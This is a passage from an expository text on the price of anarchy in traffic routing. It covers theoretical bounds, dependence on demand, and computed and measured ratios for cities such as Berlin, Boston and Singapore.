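| Friedrichshain (Berlin) | 523 | 1.15 | 4.4 |
| Mitte, Prenzlauer Berg and Friedrichshain (Berlin) | 2,184 | 1.07 | 2.2 |
| Chicago (simplified) | 2,950 | 1.02 | 1.6 |
| Winnipeg | 2,975 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| Neukölln (Berlin) | 4,040 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
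| All of Berlin | 19,570 | 1.04 | 2.4 |

The last column compares each equilibrium trip with the fastest route on empty roads. In Friedrichshain, for example, 1 percent of drivers take at least 4.4 times as long as they would with no other traffic.

A navigation service could not easily achieve even these savings, because the optimum sends some drivers on long detours. In Friedrichshain's optimum, 1 percent of drivers take more than twice as long as the fastest driver making the same trip. Jahn and colleagues therefore computed the best plan that uses only routes whose equilibrium travel times are within 2 percent of the fastest. In Friedrichshain this plan lowers the total from 682 to 621, about two thirds of the way to the optimum of 591. The plan is still not fully fair, because 1 percent of drivers take at least 1.65 times as long as the fastest.

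### Roads that take time even when empty

Pigou's rising link costs nothing when empty, but driving along an empty road still takes time. Correa and colleagues use this to improve the bound 1/(1 − β), where β is the ratio parameter for negligible players. Let x be an equilibrium, and suppose that on every resource the cost when empty is at least a fraction η of the equilibrium cost:

c_e(0) ≥ η·c_e(x_e).

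Write M_e(x) = c_e(x) − c_e(0) for the part of the cost that comes from congestion. If the class of cost functions contains M_e whenever it contains c_e, the definition of β applies to M_e. The constant c_e(0) cancels from the error term, and for any feasible y,

y_e·[c_e(x_e) − c_e(y_e)] = y_e·[M_e(x_e) − M_e(y_e)] ≤ β·x_e·M_e(x_e) ≤ (1 − η)·β·x_e·c_e(x_e).

The rest of the earlier proof goes through with (1 − η)β in place of β, so

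C(x) ≤ C(y)/(1 − (1 − η)β).

Since β is at most 1, the bound is never more than 1/η, however steep the costs are. The factor by which demand must grow for the optimum to cost as much as the equilibrium also falls, from 1 + β to 1 + (1 − η)β.

| η | Affine | Degree at most 2 | Degree at most 3 | Degree at most 4 | Any nondecreasing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.626 | 1.896 | 2.151 | none |
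| 1/4 | 1.231 | 1.406 | 1.549 | 1.670 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1.143 | 1.238 | 1.309 | 1.365 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 1.067 | 1.106 | 1.134 | 1.154 | 1.333 |

Networks of two parallel links attain these values. For degree four and η = 1/2, suppose one unit of load is split between a link with constant cost 1 per unit and a link with cost ½ + ½x⁴ per unit, where x is the load on that second link. At equilibrium, all the load uses the second link, and the total cost is 1. The minimum total cost is 0.733, reached when 0.669 of the load uses the second link, so the ratio is 1.365.

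Correa and colleagues chose η = 1/2 because car trips in American cities seemed to take at most twice as long in congestion as on empty roads. That is a statement about whole trips, while the condition concerns every single road. But the proof can make do with an average. Let s be the share of the total equilibrium cost that comes from congestion, so that Σ_e x_e·M_e(x_e) = s·C(x). Summing the first inequality above over the resources, without the last step, gives

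C(x) ≤ C(y)/(1 − β·s).

According to the Texas Transportation Institute's 2005 figures, the ratio of congested to free-flowing travel time was 1.75 in Los Angeles, the most congested American city, and averaged 1.48 in very large urban areas. These ratios correspond to s = 0.43 and s = 0.32. If delays are polynomials of degree four and drivers are at equilibrium, the price of anarchy is at most 1.30 for Los Angeles and 1.21 for the average very large urban area.

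Time on empty roads explains only part of the gap between the bounds and the ratios computed in the simulations. In Friedrichshain, some trips take 4.4 times as long as on empty roads, which is possible only if η is at most about 1/4 on some road. The bound that requires the condition on every road is therefore at least 1.67, well above the computed ratio of 1.15. Sioux Falls is even more congested, but its ratio is only 1.03.

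### Light and heavy traffic

In Pigou's two-link network, with costs 1 and x, the ratio can be low even when congestion is heavy. If the demand is M instead of 1, both the drivers and the planner put all traffic on the rising link up to M = 1/2, and the ratio is 1. Between 1/2 and 1, the drivers still use only the rising link, while the planner moves the traffic above 1/2 to the constant link, and the ratio is M²/(M − 1/4). It peaks at 4/3 when M = 1. Beyond that, every driver has a cost of 1 and the planner saves only 1/4 in total, so the ratio is M/(M − 1/4), which is 1.14 at M = 2 and 1.03 at M = 10.

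Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, prove that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic on every network with polynomial costs, if each origin-destination pair keeps a fixed share of the total demand. The 4/3 bound for affine costs is still tight at every level of demand because some network attains it at each level, but on any one of those networks the ratio approaches 1 as demand grows or shrinks.

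The light-traffic result is easy to see if each origin-destination pair has a single fastest route on empty roads. When demand is low enough, that route remains the fastest even if it carries all the pair's traffic, and it also has the lowest marginal cost. The equilibrium and the optimum are then identical, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1.

As demand grows, the highest powers of the load increasingly dominate the costs. If every cost were exactly q_e·x^d, the total cost C would equal (d + 1)·Φ, where Φ is the function that an equilibrium minimises, so the equilibrium would be optimal. If the degrees differ, the share of the load on routes with higher-degree costs tends to zero whenever a lower-degree route is available.

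For costs that are not polynomials, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues require regular variation. A function c varies regularly at infinity if c(tx)/c(t) has a finite, nonzero limit as t grows, for every fixed x > 0. They choose one such function as a benchmark and divide each link's cost by it. Each quotient must have a limit as the load grows, which may be zero or infinite. A route's limit is the highest among its links, an origin-destination pair's limit is the lowest among its routes, and the network's limit is the highest among its pairs. If the network's limit is neither zero nor infinite, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic grows. The light-traffic theorem is the same, with limits at zero load.

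Smooth, convex costs are not enough without this condition. The counterexample has three parallel links with costs

x^d·[1 + ½·sin(ln x)], x^d and x^d·[1 + ½·cos(ln x)],

where d is at least 2. The ratio stays above 1 by at least a fixed amount at every level of demand, and it repeats each time demand grows by a factor of e^(2π), about 535.

The equilibrium is never optimal. The planner's marginal cost on each link is c(x) multiplied by 1 + x·c'(x)/c(x). The three links have equal costs at equilibrium, so the equilibrium could be optimal only if x·c'(x)/c(x) were also equal on all three. On the second link this value is d. It equals d on the first link only where the sine is 1 or −1, and on the third only where the cosine is 1 or −1. At such loads, the costs of the first and third links are 3/2 or 1/2 times x^d, so they can be equal only if the d-th powers of the two loads are equal or differ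 by a factor of 3. But the logarithms of those loads differ by at least π/2, so the d-th powers differ by a factor of at least 4.8.

With polynomial costs, how fast the price of anarchy approaches 1 depends on the degrees. For two links with costs x and x² and total traffic M, it is about 1 + M/4 in light traffic and 1 + 0.089/√M in heavy traffic. If all roads have the standard delay function with the same degree d, Wu and colleagues found that the excess over 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/M^d as traffic grows.

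Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also computed the ratio for Sioux Falls, scaling all 528 demands up and down together. It is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, then rises, and eventually falls back towards 1. At the usual demand of about 360,000 trips an hour, it is already falling and equals 1.005, lower than the 1.03 that Jahn and colleagues found. One difference is that Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues allowed only the five routes between each origin and destination that are shortest when the roads are empty, which limits the planner as well as the drivers.

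### Several demands at once

Real demand grows unevenly. At rush hour, for example, traffic to the centre grows much more than traffic between suburbs. If the proportions can change, the ratio may stay high even as total traffic grows without limit. Suppose one unit of load always travels over Pigou's two links, while more and more traffic uses a separate road with zero cost. That road adds nothing to the equilibrium cost or the optimal cost, so the ratio remains 4/3. To rule this out, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues require that the origin-destination pairs whose costs grow like the benchmark keep a non-negligible share of the traffic, and that no pair's costs grow faster than the benchmark.

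The price of anarchy can have several peaks between light and heavy traffic. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, studied networks with one origin and one destination. The ratio varies smoothly with demand except at breakpoints, where the set of lowest-cost routes changes. With affine costs, it is highest at a breakpoint. In Pigou's two-link network, this breakpoint is at a demand of 1, where the cost of the variable-cost link reaches that of the constant-cost link.

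*Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2026) extends this analysis to any number of demands that vary independently. Let V(μ) be the minimum of Φ when the demands are μ_1, …, μ_n. Wang, Shao and Wu prove that V is continuously differentiable and that its derivative with respect to μ_i is the equilibrium travel cost λ_i of pair i. The total cost at equilibrium is therefore Σ_i μ_i·λ_i(μ). If the cost functions are continuously differentiable and semi-convex, the price of anarchy is also continuously differentiable at any μ where small changes in demand leave the set of used routes unchanged.

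The ratio can have kinks only where the used routes change, and the demands at which it has a kink form a set of volume zero. If every link's cost is either constant or has a positive slope everywhere, this set lies within a union of countably many smooth surfaces, each with one dimension fewer than the space of demands. Routes can also change without causing a kink. Wang and colleagues construct a network whose equilibrium keeps switching routes near a set of demands of positive length, while its cost remains smooth.

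With affine costs q_e·x + r_e, the surfaces are flat. The planner's marginal cost at load x is 2q_e·x + r_e, which is the ordinary cost at load 2x. An allocation y is therefore optimal for demands μ exactly when 2y is an equilibrium for demands 2μ. When the planner's routes change at some demand, the drivers' routes change in the same way at twice that demand. On Pigou's links, the planner's change occurs at M = 1/2 and the drivers' at M = 1. On the Sioux Falls network with affine costs, Wang and colleagues increased all demands in proportion and found 247 breakpoints of the optimum, each matched by a breakpoint of the equilibrium at twice the demand.

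They also prove that, with affine costs, the highest ratio over a region of demands with the same used routes lies on the region's boundary. Their example has links from A to B and from B to C that cost x, and a direct link from A to C that costs x + 90. Demands of 30 from A to B and 30 from B to C have only one route each, but the 15 units from A to C can go through B or take the direct link. At equilibrium all 15 units go through B, where each link carries 45 and the trip costs 90, the same as the empty direct link. The total cost is 2·45² = 4,050. A planner minimizing total cost would send all 15 over the direct link, for a total of 2·30² + 15·105 = 3,375. The ratio is 6/5, the highest in that region.

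If the two local demands double to 60, through drivers choose the direct link on their own, because the travel time through B is now at least 120. The added traffic makes every trip take longer, but the ratio falls to 1, so the equilibrium is efficient.

A kink may also appear because travellers whose own demand has not changed switch routes. On the Sioux Falls network, Wang and colleagues varied only the demand between nodes 10 and 16, and all of that traffic stayed on one direct link. The ratio still had two kinks close together, because drivers on two other trips changed their routes.

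### Computed ratios for city roads

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the main roads in Boston, London and New York using online maps. They gave each road the standard delay function with an exponent of 10, a free-flow speed based on the speed limit and a capacity of about 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane. In each city, all traffic travelled from one origin to one destination.

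| City | Trip | Links | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 246 | 1.30 |
| London | Borough to Farringdon | 217 | 1.24 |
| New York | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 319 | 1.28 |

These values are the peaks of each curve as demand varies. Boston's peak occurs at 10,000 vehicles an hour, where coordination would save drivers about 23 percent of their travel time. For costs of degree ten, the theoretical upper bound on the ratio is 3.51.

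The peaks Youn and colleagues found are higher than most of the ratios in the simulations of Jahn and colleagues, but the two are hard to compare. Jahn and colleagues used surveyed demand between hundreds or thousands of pairs of places, while Youn and colleagues searched for the worst level of a single demand and used much steeper costs. Both groups computed the equilibrium and the optimum by solving optimisation problems, and neither observed any drivers.

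Braess's paradox also occurs in the model. At the demand levels that Youn and colleagues tested, closing any one of six links in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York would reduce the equilibrium travel time. They note that the links with this effect can differ for other origins and destinations, so the result does not establish which roads should be closed.

Traffic measurements can replace some of these assumptions. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to estimate the demand between places and the drivers' cost functions. A later study of Singapore gives their average ratio as about 1.5. Their method, inverse optimisation, looks for cost functions under which the observed traffic would be an equilibrium, so it assumes equilibrium and cannot test for it. Computing the optimum also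 requires the delay at loads the roads may never have carried, so the ratio depends on how well the estimated functions extrapolate.

### Recorded trips in Singapore

In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) studied the morning trips of 15,875 students, who carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. About 57 percent used public transport.

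Monnot and colleagues compared the recorded trips with trips on empty roads, using travel times from Google's route planner, because estimating the optimum would have required every traveller's demand and every road's cost function. No plan can make a trip faster than it would be without other traffic, so dividing the recorded travel time by the empty-road time gives an upper bound on the ratio of recorded to optimal travel time. This bound was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars.

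They call this quotient the "stress of catastrophe", because it also reflects a problem that the price of anarchy does not. In a city-wide traffic jam, a planner may be unable to route traffic much better than the drivers do. The price of anarchy is then close to 1, but the quotient is high.

The value for cars does not by itself rule out a ratio above 4/3. It does imply that congestion accounts for at most 1 − 1/1.86, or 46 percent, of travel time by car. If delays are polynomials of degree four, the averaged bound above then gives a ratio of at most 1/(1 − 0.535·0.46), or about 1.33. This also assumes that the drivers are at equilibrium and that the students' car trips are typical of all car traffic.

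The evidence on equilibrium is mixed. Among students who always used the same means of transport, about 94 percent also kept to the same route. But the route a student keeps to may not be a best reply. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood within the same 20 minutes for the same school, by the same means of transport. In each group, they measured how much longer the other students took than the fastest one. The difference averaged 6 minutes, with a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds. The average trip lasted about 29 minutes.

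Some of this gap comes from differences in walking distance and from sensor errors, and some students may prefer a cheaper or more comfortable route. But the comparison leaves out any faster route that no student in the group used. The gap is large enough to matter for the theory, since even a 10 percent tolerance for slower routes can raise the total cost well above that of the exact equilibrium.

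An earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), reported an "Empirical Price of Anarchy" between 1.11 and 1.22. The lower figure divides recorded times by the fastest times the route planner gave for heavy traffic, so it measures how far individuals are from their own best choice. It is not a lower bound on the price of anarchy, because at an exact equilibrium every driver is on a fastest route at current traffic, and the ratio would be 1 however inefficient the equilibrium was. The later version drops the lower bound and revises the upper one to 1.34.

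| Study | Cost functions | Equilibrium | Optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahn and colleagues | Standard road-delay formula | Computed | Computed | 1.02 to 1.15 |
| Youn and colleagues | Same formula, exponent 10 | Computed | Computed | Peaks of 1.24 to 1.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Estimated from traffic data | Assumed in the estimation | Computed from the estimates | About 1.5 on average |
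| Monnot and colleagues | None needed | Recorded trips | Replaced by empty roads | At most 1.34 |

Monnot and colleagues calculate that if Singapore's ratio were 2.151, the average commuter would lose another 17 minutes, and they describe the worst-case bound as a pessimistic prediction. The theorem sets an upper limit rather than forecasting the ratio for any one network, so a city with a ratio of 1.3 is as consistent with it as one with a ratio of 2.1. A reliable measurement above 2.151 would mean that one of the theorem's assumptions fails in that city, not that the theorem is false. Delays might rise more steeply than assumed, for example, or drivers might not be at equilibrium. The measurements can show how much a city would gain from tolls or central routing.

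### Route choice in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the cost functions and can calculate the equilibrium and the optimum exactly, so only the subjects' behaviour is unknown. Youn and colleagues cite experiments by Selten and colleagues and by Rapoport and colleagues as evidence that people choosing routes pursue their own interest rather than the lowest total cost for the group. This supports using equilibrium to model drivers. The experiments cannot show how inefficient real roads are, because the experimenter also chooses the network, which determines the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost.

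The number of players also affects the ratio, because indivisible players on Pigou's links can have several equilibria with different total costs. Suppose ten players choose between a link that costs each user 1 and a link that costs each user a tenth of the number of players on it. There is an equilibrium where all ten use the second link, with a ratio of 1.33, and another where only nine do, with a ratio of 1.21.
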